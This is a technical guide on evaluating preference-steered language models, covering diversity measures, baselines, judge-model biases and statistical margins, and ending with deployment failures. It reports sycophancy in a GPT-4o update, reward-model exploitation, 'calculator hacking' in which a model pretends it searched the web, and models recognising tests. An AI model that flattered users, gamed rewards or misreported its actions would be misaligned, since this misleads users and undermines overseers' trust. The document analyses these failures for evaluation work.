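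NoveltyBench tested 20 models released by early 2025 on 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. Each model wrote ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 clusters and GPT-4o 2.88. In the Gemma 2 family, the average fell as model size increased, from 5.66 to 3.25 to 3.03, but in the Llama family the 405B model had more clusters (3.20) than the 70B model (2.49). Llama 3.2 1B had the most clusters, 6.74, but its utility was only 2.81, compared with 4.63 for the smallest Gemma 2 model. Eight people from a single institution also answered the 100 prompts that the researchers had written, and their answers were more varied than those of most models.

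These models differ in data, size and training, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of reward training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* isolates that effect by testing the same models before and after reinforcement learning on 10,000 prompts from real users. It also introduces DARLING, a method that rewards variety.

| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Clusters among ten answers | Distinct 4-grams |
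|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| After GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| After DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44.6% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| After GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| After DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

GRPO removed more than half of the smaller model's clusters, while distinct 4-grams fell by only about one point. In the larger model, clusters fell but distinct 4-grams rose. A developer who tracked only distinct 4-grams would have missed the smaller model's loss of diversity and reported a gain for the larger model.

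DARLING multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. In a group of eight, an answer of quality 6 that matches three others gets 6 × 4/7 ≈ 3.4, while a unique answer of quality 5 keeps its full 5. The policy therefore learns more from the unique answer.

The results suggest that a model can gain quality without losing variety, but the comparison favors DARLING in two ways. The classifier used in its training learned from the same human labels as the classifier that counts the clusters in the test. DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which improves results with noisy rewards, so the variety bonus may not explain the whole gain in win rate. One printed example shows a possible drawback. When a user asked where to shop for a leather wallet, and wanted one suggestion without the reasoning, the original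 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, the model named three different shops in four answers, but it justified each of them at length despite the request.

### Base models as a source of variety

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama-3-8B with its Instruct version, which is fully trained for chat use. The base model's ten answers formed 8.13 clusters on average, with an average quality score of 1.28. The Instruct model averaged 2.58 clusters and a quality score of 7.62. Given the base model's low quality score, much of its variety is probably unusable.

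Shypula and colleagues measured effective diversity, the diversity that remains after removing unusable answers. They collected 32 answers to each of 108 programming tasks and 100 story prompts from several families of Llama models. Models trained on preferences produced valid programs that were more alike than those from models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they produced so many more of them that their effective diversity was higher overall. In programming, the advantage was clear for reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for DPO. In story writing, both had higher effective diversity than supervised fine-tuning, according to a language model that judged quality and similarity.

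This does not contradict the other results, because reward training can make the good answers more alike and still give the user more distinct good answers if the starting model often failed. A model that already writes adequate answers most of the time has less to gain and may only lose variety. That could explain why GRPO reduced diversity so much in the Instruct models, which were already competent.

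BACo, the method of Wang and colleagues, combines the base and Instruct models during generation. In its best version, the Instruct model generates the next token if its most likely token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model generates it when the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold. Raising the threshold gives more variety. In a human evaluation on NoveltyBench prompts, four annotators preferred BACo to the Instruct model for variety 79% of the time, though their agreement was only modest. They also rated BACo's quality higher, at 4.04 against 2.83 out of 5, but the automatic quality scores were nearly equal.

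Sumita and colleagues join the two models permanently, taking the first i layers from the chat-trained model and the rest from its base model, without further training. They tested every split of LLaMA 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on translation, summarization, stories and dialogue, with ten answers to each of 500 prompts per task. With more layers from the base model, diversity of meaning generally moved toward the base model's. They warn that a merged model may lose some of the safety behavior learned in chat training, which could be a serious problem where harmlessness is an objective.

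### Comparing models by curve

A developer can make almost any model more varied by raising the temperature, a number that divides the token scores before the model turns them into probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 52%, 28% and 20% at a temperature of 2. Comparing two models only at their default temperature can therefore be misleading, as these invented results show:

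| Temperature | Steered model: quality | Steered model: clusters | Baseline: quality | Baseline: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The baseline has more clusters than the steered model at every temperature, but fewer at equal quality. At a quality of 6.0, the steered model has 5.0 clusters and the baseline has 4.5. At 6.6, the steered model has about 3.8, by interpolation, and the baseline has 3.0. The developer should compare the models only over the range of quality that both reach, and should report whether the curves cross.

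*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* makes this comparison at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. DARLING's curve lies above those of GRPO and the original model at both sizes. Wang and colleagues summarize such curves by the area under them (a form of hypervolume) and by the share of the best overall trade-offs that each method supplies. Their results also depend on how diversity is measured. The Instruct model supplied 49% of the best trade-offs on word-based measures but 29% on measures of meaning. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher figure to long, poor answers written at high temperatures. A version of BACo that switched between models at random also did well on word-based measures and much worse on meaning.

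Sumita and colleagues compared their merged models with the original models sampled at temperatures from 0 to 2, on translation and summarization. Quality stayed fairly stable up to a temperature of 1 and then fell sharply. With LLaMA 2, the merged models had at least twice the hypervolume of either original model on both tasks, whether diversity was measured by wording or by meaning. The merged models' curve had 31 points and each original model's had 11, which favors merging, but probably not by enough to explain gaps that large.

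The Qwen results are weaker. Merging was no better on diversity of meaning than changing the base model's temperature. Merging easily beat the chat-trained model, but that model produced lower-quality answers than its base model on both tasks, probably because the prompts lacked the chat format it was trained on.

### When less variety is the aim

Variety can be undesirable when a prompt has one right answer or calls for faithfulness to a source. Sumita and colleagues make this point about translation and summarization, and describe their method as a way to control variety rather than maximize it. The problem is clearer with safety refusals. A model that refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and complies otherwise is more varied than one that always refuses, but a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

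The objection is sound, so a diversity score makes sense only for some prompts. A developer can first sort the test prompts into those with many good answers and those with few, and treat variety in the second group as inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to select their 1,000 prompts from real users, and its choices matched human labels 85% of the time. For a steered model, the sorting may depend on the weight given to each reward. A question about marketing tricks has many good answers when all the weight is on helpfulness, but perhaps only a refusal when it is all on harmlessness.

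Low variety is also less harmful if the user can ask for something different. Zhang and colleagues found that models gave more varied answers when the earlier answers stayed in the conversation and the prompt asked for a new one. This doesn't help when many users each ask once and get the same plot.

### Variety at each preference setting

Few if any papers seem to measure how varied a steered model's answers are at each setting. Karouzos and Aletras scored one answer per prompt at each setting, which is enough to compute a mean but not to compare repeated answers to the same prompt. The examples that He and colleagues print also have one answer per prompt and setting. *MATO* (2026), which steers a model during generation, changes the weights on helpfulness and humor in steps of 0.2 and plots the reward for each objective.

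The variety of answers likely differs between settings. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, where the policy either refuses or explains, two answers are of different types 50% of the time at equal weights, 21% of the time at a helpfulness weight of 0.4, and about 0.01% of the time at the extremes. The equal-weight setting looks the most varied, but only because the policy switches between two one-sided answers. Counting only answers that reach a minimum score on both objectives would reveal this.

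Diversity might follow a different pattern in methods that average specialists' parameters. Sumita and colleagues merged models by stacking layers, and some of the merged models used more varied wording than either source model. For LLaMA 2 stories, this was true of 25 of the 31 splits. Because stacking layers differs from averaging parameters, this is only a hint that tests at the two extremes can miss what happens in between.

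A full test with eleven settings, five temperatures and ten answers to each of 500 prompts would require 275,000 answers. Using three settings and 200 prompts would reduce this to 30,000, slightly fewer than LambdaMix generated during its whole training. A developer who can't generate that many could collect ten answers to each of the 200 prompts at one temperature and three settings. This takes 6,000 answers and is enough to detect a model that has only one answer for each setting.

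## Comparing a steered model with its baselines

A steered model can beat the model it started from for reasons unrelated to steering, such as more training, longer answers or extra computation per answer. Each baseline helps to separate these explanations:

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Untrained reference model | Did training help at all? |
| The same model with its priorities in the prompt | Would instructions have been enough? |
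| A specialist for each setting | What does one model lose by covering every setting? |
| Merged specialists | Was joint training necessary? |
| Best-of-N selection with the same rewards | Was training necessary, given these rewards? |

A trained model may not outperform even the untrained one. On the rewriting task with Qwen3.5-9B, Karouzos and Aletras trained a policy with the preference weights in its prompt. Its hypervolume was 0.332, compared with 0.342 for the untrained model.

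Specialists are a fair comparison only if they have the same capacity as the steered model. Testing a specialist with an adapter of twice the rank would show whether LambdaMix's lead at equal weights comes from its second adapter.

The value of joint training depends on the task. On the helpfulness task with Qwen3.5-9B, averaging the parameters of two specialists gave a hypervolume of 0.743, well below LambdaMix's 0.874. On the rewriting task, averaging scored higher than standard LambdaMix, 0.419 to 0.386, but that gap amounts to roughly four of the 111 test comments.

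Best-of-N selection can be steered without any training, because the developer can rank the N answers by the weighted sum of rewards at any setting. If the sums follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The KL divergence from the reference model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.84 for N = 16. The best possible policy at that KL divergence would reach 1.92 standard deviations above the mean, so training could do only slightly better at the same divergence. Neither Karouzos and Aletras nor *MATO* lists best-of-N among its baselines.

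### What a prompt achieves without training

*MATO* (short for multi-objective alignment with test-time optimization) shows how strong a prompted baseline can be. The test had 945 questions, each with four preferences, such as a vivid style or an explanation for beginners. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on each preference:

| Model | No preferences given | Preferences in the prompt | MATO |
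|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.58 | 2.78 | 2.99 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.66 | 4.19 | 4.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 3.97 | 4.08 |

With the two 8B models, the prompt alone achieves more than 80% of MATO's gain. In a separate test with two preferences per question, the prompt scored 4.31 and MATO scored 4.33, although MATO took at least twice as long per token. The gap was larger with six preferences, where the prompt scored 3.51 and MATO scored 3.88.

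MATO needs no training either. It runs the model with a separate prompt for each objective and treats the log-ratio between the prompted and unprompted probabilities of a token as a reward, by analogy with DPO's implicit reward. It then combines the separate predictions and gives more weight to whichever objective is behind:

new weight ∝ user's weight × e^(−reward so far / τ)

The parameter τ sets how closely the method keeps to the user's weights. If the user asks for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the rewards so far are 2 and 1, the new weights at τ = 1 are 0.46 and 0.54. The correction can therefore give more weight to the objective the user weighted less, although in a printed example with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the more heavily weighted objective still finished ahead.

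The prompt gave weaker control. When the weights on helpfulness and humor varied, the prompted model earned high rewards, but its results were unevenly spread across the settings. Models trained on the two rewards had smooth, evenly spread fronts with lower scores. A fair comparison requires as much effort on the prompt's wording as on the steered model's settings.

### Matching the budgets

The methods that Karouzos and Aletras compare use different amounts of training:

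| Method | Training runs | Training answers | Stored adapter parameters | Settings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| Merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

Giving each specialist as many answers as LambdaMix measures what one model loses by covering every setting. A developer with a fixed budget should instead give the five specialists 6,400 answers each. Reporting both comparisons avoids a dispute over which is fair.

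Methods without training need more computation at inference. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per question, so after about 2,100 questions it has generated as many extra answers as LambdaMix did in training. In the helpfulness and humor test, the reinforcement learning baseline took 144 hours to train and then 0.05 seconds to generate each token, compared with 0.16 for MATO. If training and generation use the same hardware, the trained model saves enough time over MATO to make up for its training after about 4.7 million tokens, or 16,000 answers of 300 tokens. Rewards-in-Context, which trained in 3.4 hours, does so after about 370 such answers.

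Runs with the same β can end at different KL divergences from the reference model, so a method with a higher reward and a higher KL divergence may simply have trained further. To check this, the developer can plot reward against KL divergence for several checkpoints and compare the methods over the range of KL divergence they share. Users do not care about KL divergence in itself, so this check is for comparing training methods rather than finished products.

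Decoding settings can also create a difference between models. Raising MATO's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered its average self-estimated reward by 10%. Karouzos and Aletras use the most probable token at every step for all methods. This is fair, but it gives little evidence about the sampled answers that many users receive. The length limit, system prompt and test prompts should also be the same for every method, and no test prompt should appear in any method's training data.

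### Scoring with the training rewards

Many papers score steered models with the same reward models used to train them. Because reward models learn from human preferences, He and colleagues defend them as a stand-in for people, but agree that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. However, training favors any output that the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

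According to *MATO*, trained methods are more likely to exploit reward models without giving meaningful answers. In one example, a user asks for a story about nuclear physics, and humor has a weight of 0.7. The reinforcement learning baseline generates repeated statements that it isn't an expert and isn't sure it should answer. MATO generates a story about a scientist who tries to power a toaster with breakfast cereal.

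The example shows a poor answer, but the paper does not report the reward for that answer, so the example is not direct evidence of exploitation. The trained methods also scored lower overall than the untrained ones, even though the scores came from the reward models used in training. Successful exploitation should have raised those scores. Concern about exploitation is reasonable in general, but poor training would explain this case just as well.

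Using a held-out reward model, one that no method trained on, removes the most direct route to exploitation, but that model still has to be accurate. Liu, Yi and colleagues (*Elephant in the Room*, 2024) used GPT-4 to clean the HH-RLHF dataset and then tested ten models used as reward models in earlier work. On one set of helpfulness pairs, accuracy ranged from 25% for Beaver-7B to 80% for Starling-34B, where guessing would give 50%. Beaver-7B scored 87% on the chat questions of another benchmark, so accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Karouzos and Aletras also use Beaver-7B reward models, but possibly a different version.

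Liu and colleagues also compared reward scores with human scores for answers from a policy trained with PPO. GPT-J's scores agreed poorly with the human scores, while Starling-34B's agreed reasonably well. Because GPT-4 produced the cleaned labels, the accuracies partly measure agreement with GPT-4. A held-out reward model can also share the training reward model's errors if both learned from similar pairs, so the developer should choose one trained on different data.

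### Position bias in judge models

A judge model can compare two answers directly and take the user's preference setting into account, but its verdict may depend on their order. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed three judges pairs of summaries in both orders and counted the cases in which the order affected the verdict:

| Judge | Order-dependent cases | Chose the second answer both times | Chose the first answer both times | Other inconsistencies |
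|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 87% | 0.1% | 12% |

Position bias varies so much that a general figure is of little use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at 10–15% for GPT-4 and 5–10% for Claude, yet in this test the Claude model was the most affected. Research reviewed in *DIAL* (2026) found that the bias also varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

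A developer can cancel out a judge's consistent preference for one position by having it judge every pair in both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie, but this also hides differences between the models. Suppose a steered model wins 36% of the pairs, loses 24% and ties the other 40% because the judge's verdict changed with the order. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 56%, although the model won 60% of the decided pairs. The developer should report the share of ties and use a different judge if that share is large.

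Order can also bias judges that score one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges on four datasets and found that the order in which a scoring guide lists the possible scores affects which score the judge picks. Rotating the list so that every score appears equally often in each position balances out this effect.

### Length and familiarity

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the two answers' difference in length. Setting that difference to 0 gives the win rate the model would have had with answers of equal length. For example, if quality adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning and extra length adds 0.5, the raw win rate is 67% and the corrected one is 55%.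 The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chat Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

The correction can also remove real quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares three styles of GPT-4 answer with the standard AlpacaEval answers:

| Style of answer | Win rate, people | Win rate, judge | Win rate, judge with length control |
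|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates differ from the human win rates by 4 points on average, and the length-corrected ones differ by 16. A longer answer often contains more information, and the regression treats that benefit as bias. The paper instead proposes comparing answers with competitors of similar length, which brought the judge's win rates within about 1 point of the human ones. The correction's larger error is compatible with its improved correlation with Chat Arena, because a correction can help rank many different models and still fail when one model's style is deliberately changed.

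A steered model's style changes with the reward weights, so controlling for length could hide part of the change the user asked for. The developer should report both raw and length-controlled win rates, along with the mean length at each setting.

Judges may also favor their own model family. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes research in which judges preferred their own answers and, more generally, text that they could easily predict. *Play Favorites* (2025) offers a statistical method for measuring this bias. A simple check is to have people and the judge compare the same answers. For example, people might prefer answers from the judge's family to those of a common competitor 50% of the time, while the judge prefers them 58% of the time. If the judge overrates other families by 1 percentage point, its preference for its own family is about 7 points. This bias should mostly cancel when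 the steered model and its baselines share a base model. It matters more when the competitor comes from another family, or when the judge's family supplied some of the training answers.

Adding a judge from another model family helps test whether a result depends on the judge. In *MATO*, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored answers from Qwen and Llama models. With Qwen3-8B, MATO met all four preferences in 75% of answers according to GPT-4o but only 51% according to Claude. The two judges' rankings of the methods mostly matched, but with Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o scored OPAD, another method without training, slightly above the plain prompt (68% to 66%), while Claude scored it slightly below (39% to 42%).

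### Human evaluation and general ability

People are the best check on automatic scorers, but they make errors too. *DIAL* cites evidence of substantial uncertainty in human evaluation, and *Play Favorites* reviews research that found people, like judge models, can overlook misinformation and be influenced by style and apparent authority.

Inconsistent judgements pull win rates toward 50%. Suppose one model is truly better on 60% of prompts, and two people agree on 75% of comparisons. If their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each person is right about 85% of the time and the measured win rate is 57%. Evaluators of a steered model also need to know the preference setting. A practical compromise is to use an automatic judge for every prompt, and people for a random subset and the cases where automatic scorers disagree.

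An answer can score well on each objective without doing the task. In one example from *MATO*, the user asks for a sentence containing the words bench, kid, line, ride and sit. The untrained model writes "The bench kid line ride sit" and scores 1 on three of four preferences. MATO's answer starts with the same ungrammatical string, adds a description of children on benches and bicycles, and scores from 3 to 5. The judge was told to consider only the stated preference.

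The same paper therefore separately scores how well each answer meets the original request. With Llama-3.1-8B, OPAD followed the preferences slightly better than the plain prompt (4.03 to 3.97) but met the original request less well (3.58 to 4.06), so the preference score alone would make OPAD look like an improvement.

Training can also damage abilities that the test prompts don't cover. A developer should run both the reference model and the steered model on unrelated tests, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and should especially test the steered model at its extreme settings.

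### Differences between prompts

A win rate near 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points, so its 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, so a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400. The LambdaMix rewriting test used 111 comments, which gives a single rate near 45% a margin of about 9 points. Karouzos and Aletras point out that a version of LambdaMix beat the most privacy-protecting GRPO specialist on both objectives at one setting, but the two privacy scores, 0.4595 and 0.4505, differ by only one comment.

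Pairing the results by prompt gives a more precise comparison. Some prompts are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on the same prompt removes much of that shared variation. If both models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error for the difference in means on 500 prompts is 0.014 with pairing and 0.025 without. A lead of 0.02 would therefore exceed the margin of error only in the paired analysis.

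Paired resampling, also called the paired bootstrap, extends this to measures with no simple formula, such as span:

1. Put all the scores for one prompt together, from every model and every setting.
2. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500, allowing repeats.
3. Recalculate the difference between the models from the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

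If the range excludes 0, prompt choice alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Hypervolume needs more care, because noise raises it and resampling adds noise. The developer can select the non-dominated settings on half of the prompts, then calculate their hypervolume on the other half.

### Differences between settings and training runs

Testing each setting separately raises the chance of a false finding. With eleven independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Tests on the same prompts are not independent, so the actual chance is usually lower, but still above 5%. A researcher can choose a single main comparison in advance, such as the average weighted score across settings, or divide the 5% by the number of tests. With eleven settings, a difference at any one of them then counts as significant only if its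 p-value is below 0.45%.

A p-value may also reflect little more than the number of settings. He and colleagues measure control with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of settings in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. MOC and a set of models trained separately for fixed weights both scored a perfect 1.00 on both pairs of objectives. The p-values were 0.00000005 for MOC and 0.017 for the fixed models, but this difference does not show that MOC had better control. Each p-value is 2 divided by the number of possible orderings of the settings, and MOC had eleven settings while the fixed models had five.

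Resampling prompts doesn't show how much the results would change if the developer trained the model again. *MATO* gives a fixed random seed as the reason for omitting error bars. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but a different seed might give a different result. The LambdaMix tables have no error bars either.

The margin of error is wide with only a few training runs. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of s across runs, the 95% margin for the difference between two methods' mean scores is about 2.3s with three runs each and 1.5s with five. Three runs of each method at the main settings are a modest minimum, and a developer who can't do that many should treat small leads as unproven.

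### A worked comparison

All the data in this example are invented. A developer compares a steered model with a prompted baseline and three specialists on 500 prompts. All start from the same reference model, and each specialist gets as many training answers as the steered model. Held-out reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness from 0 to 1. A judge is given the preference setting and compares each answer with one from the reference model, in both orders. The last column shows the number of different usable answers among ten, on 200 prompts that have many good answers.

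| Weight on helpfulness | Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Change in helpfulness from weight 0 | Win rate | Different usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steered | 0.40 | 0.90 | – | 63% | 1.3 |
| 0 | Prompted | 0.54 | 0.80 | – | 58% | 1.8 |
| 0 | Specialist | 0.38 | 0.92 | – | 65% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | Steered | 0.66 | 0.74 | +0.26 | 61% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | Prompted | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.06 | 54% | 3.6 |
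| 0.5 | Specialist | 0.70 | 0.76 | +0.32 | 64% | 2.2 |
| 1 | Steered | 0.84 | 0.50 | +0.44 | 50% | 3.1 |
| 1 | Prompted | 0.68 | 0.62 | +0.14 | 58% | 4.5 |
| 1 | Specialist | 0.88 | 0.48 | +0.50 | 62% | 2.8 |

The hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), is 0.64 for the steered model, 0.52 for the prompted baseline and 0.68 for the specialists. At equal weights, the steered model scores higher than the prompted baseline by 0.06 in helpfulness and 0.02 in harmlessness. The developer has trained the steered model three times, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.015, which gives a margin of about 0.037 for its mean. Only the lead in helpfulness is larger than this margin.

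Steering gives clearly better control than prompting. The steered model's helpfulness span is 0.44, or 88% of the specialists' 0.50, while the prompted model's span is 28% of the specialists'. Both objectives move in the requested direction at every step.

The specialists' weighted scores are higher than the steered model's by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 at the three settings. With three runs of each and the same variation between runs, the margin is 0.034. Only the last gap exceeds it, and that gap would no longer do so after a correction for testing three settings. The steered model may score slightly lower because it covers every setting, but these data are not enough to show that.

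At equal weights, the win rates favor the steered model over the prompted baseline by 7 points, with a range of 2 to 12 from paired resampling. With all the weight on harmlessness, the steered model leads by 5 points, about the size of the margin of error.

When all the weight is on helpfulness, the steered model has a much higher reward model score than the prompted model (0.84 against 0.68) but a lower win rate from the judge (50% against 58%). Paired resampling puts the prompted model's lead in win rate at 3 to 13 points, or 2 to 14 after correcting for three tests. This lead appears in all three training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

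The developer then checks the length of the answers. At this setting, the steered model's answers average 460 tokens and the prompted model's average 290. Judges usually favor longer answers, so the judge's length bias should have helped the steered model. The held-out reward model and the one used in training may both favor longer answers too. The developer therefore asks people to compare the two models on 200 prompts. They prefer the prompted model 60% of the time, with a margin of error of 7 points, and complain that the steered model repeats itself. Based on this result, the developer trusts the judge over the reward model at this setting.

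The specialist scores even higher on helpfulness than the steered model, yet it wins 62% of its comparisons, with answers that average 350 tokens. The objective therefore does not require repetitive answers, and the likely cause of the repetition is how the steered model learned this extreme.

The steered model is probably less diverse because of reward training rather than steering. It offers fewer usable alternatives than the prompted baseline at every setting, but about as many as the specialists. When the developer raises the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 at equal weights, the steered model gives 3.7 different usable answers and still wins 58% of its comparisons, so it matches the prompted model's variety without falling below its quality.

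The developer decides to keep the steered model but not to offer the full range of weights yet. Without the faulty setting, the steered model's hypervolume falls to 0.55, only slightly above the prompted model's 0.52, so better control is now the main reason to prefer it. The developer will next test weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on new prompts to find where the answers begin to deteriorate.

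## From tests before release to deployed behaviour

Even a careful comparison covers only the attributes the developer thought to score, under conditions the developer chose. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after mostly good test results, and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. This weighting resembles the weighted sum in a steered model, except that OpenAI, not the user, sets the weights.

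The update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on Friday, April 25, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as seeking approval with answers that look better to evaluators without being better. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede every conversation). It began restoring the earlier model on Monday.

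Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI knows these facts about its own process at first hand, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account of May 2 gave an "early assessment" that several changes, including ones to memory and data, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Neither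 account reports a training run without the new reward, which would have tested this directly.

The explanation is plausible, because changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the primary reward, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points in its favor. If the reference model writes each kind half the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy behaves as follows:

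| Changes included | Flattering answer's reward minus the frank answer's | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.005% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 0.2% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 12% |
| All three | +0.2 | 88% |

Testing each change separately would reveal almost no flattery. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. One simple test would be to ask the model to assess the same business plan twice, once in a neutral request and once in a request from a user who is proud of the plan, and count how often the verdict changes.

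The A/B test could not replace this evaluation. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and thumbs ratings were also a source of reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well in both training and the A/B test.

### A reward for one personality

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called "Nerdy", which added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. During training, a separate reward encouraged this style only when those instructions were present. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the reward affected other conversations.

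After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. It then compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with these words higher.

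The habit of mentioning these creatures grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The same parameters produce the answers in both conditions, so training in one can change the other. Training on the model's answers may have spread the habit further. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many examples in its fine-tuning data.

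The evidence about the cause is stronger here than for GPT-4o because OpenAI examined the reward's scores directly. However, OpenAI does not report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so this is still not a controlled experiment.

A steered model has the same weakness if a reward that matters at one preference setting changes the answers at others. Measuring side effects by their span across settings can miss this, because a habit that becomes equally common at every setting has a span of zero. The developer therefore also needs to compare each setting with the reference model.

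### Users' prompts and longer conversations

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests. A developer with an earlier model in use can instead replay real conversations with the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues removed the old model's last answer from each conversation, had the new model write a replacement, and used automatic graders to count instances of 20 kinds of bad behavior. After the release, they compared the forecast rates with those in real use.

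The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behavior's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on a set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, were correct in 7 of the 13. The exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

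The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment again. The rates should have matched those in real use, but the largest errors remained, so most of the error came from the test software rather than the prompts. With a perfect copy of the production software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

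Realistic prompts make a test harder to recognize. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 99–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The model can therefore distinguish traditional tests from real conversations, but this doesn't show that it behaves differently as a result.

The simulation regenerates only one answer per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, which is some evidence that one answer is enough for these 20 behaviors. But other failures appear only over time. In March 2026, a change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the model seemed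 forgetful and repetitive, and that the bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use.

Users can change a steered model's reward weights in the middle of a conversation. The model's earlier answers, written at another setting, remain in the context, and the model may continue in their style. Testing each setting on prompts with no conversation history does not cover this case.

### System prompts, sampling and compressed parameters

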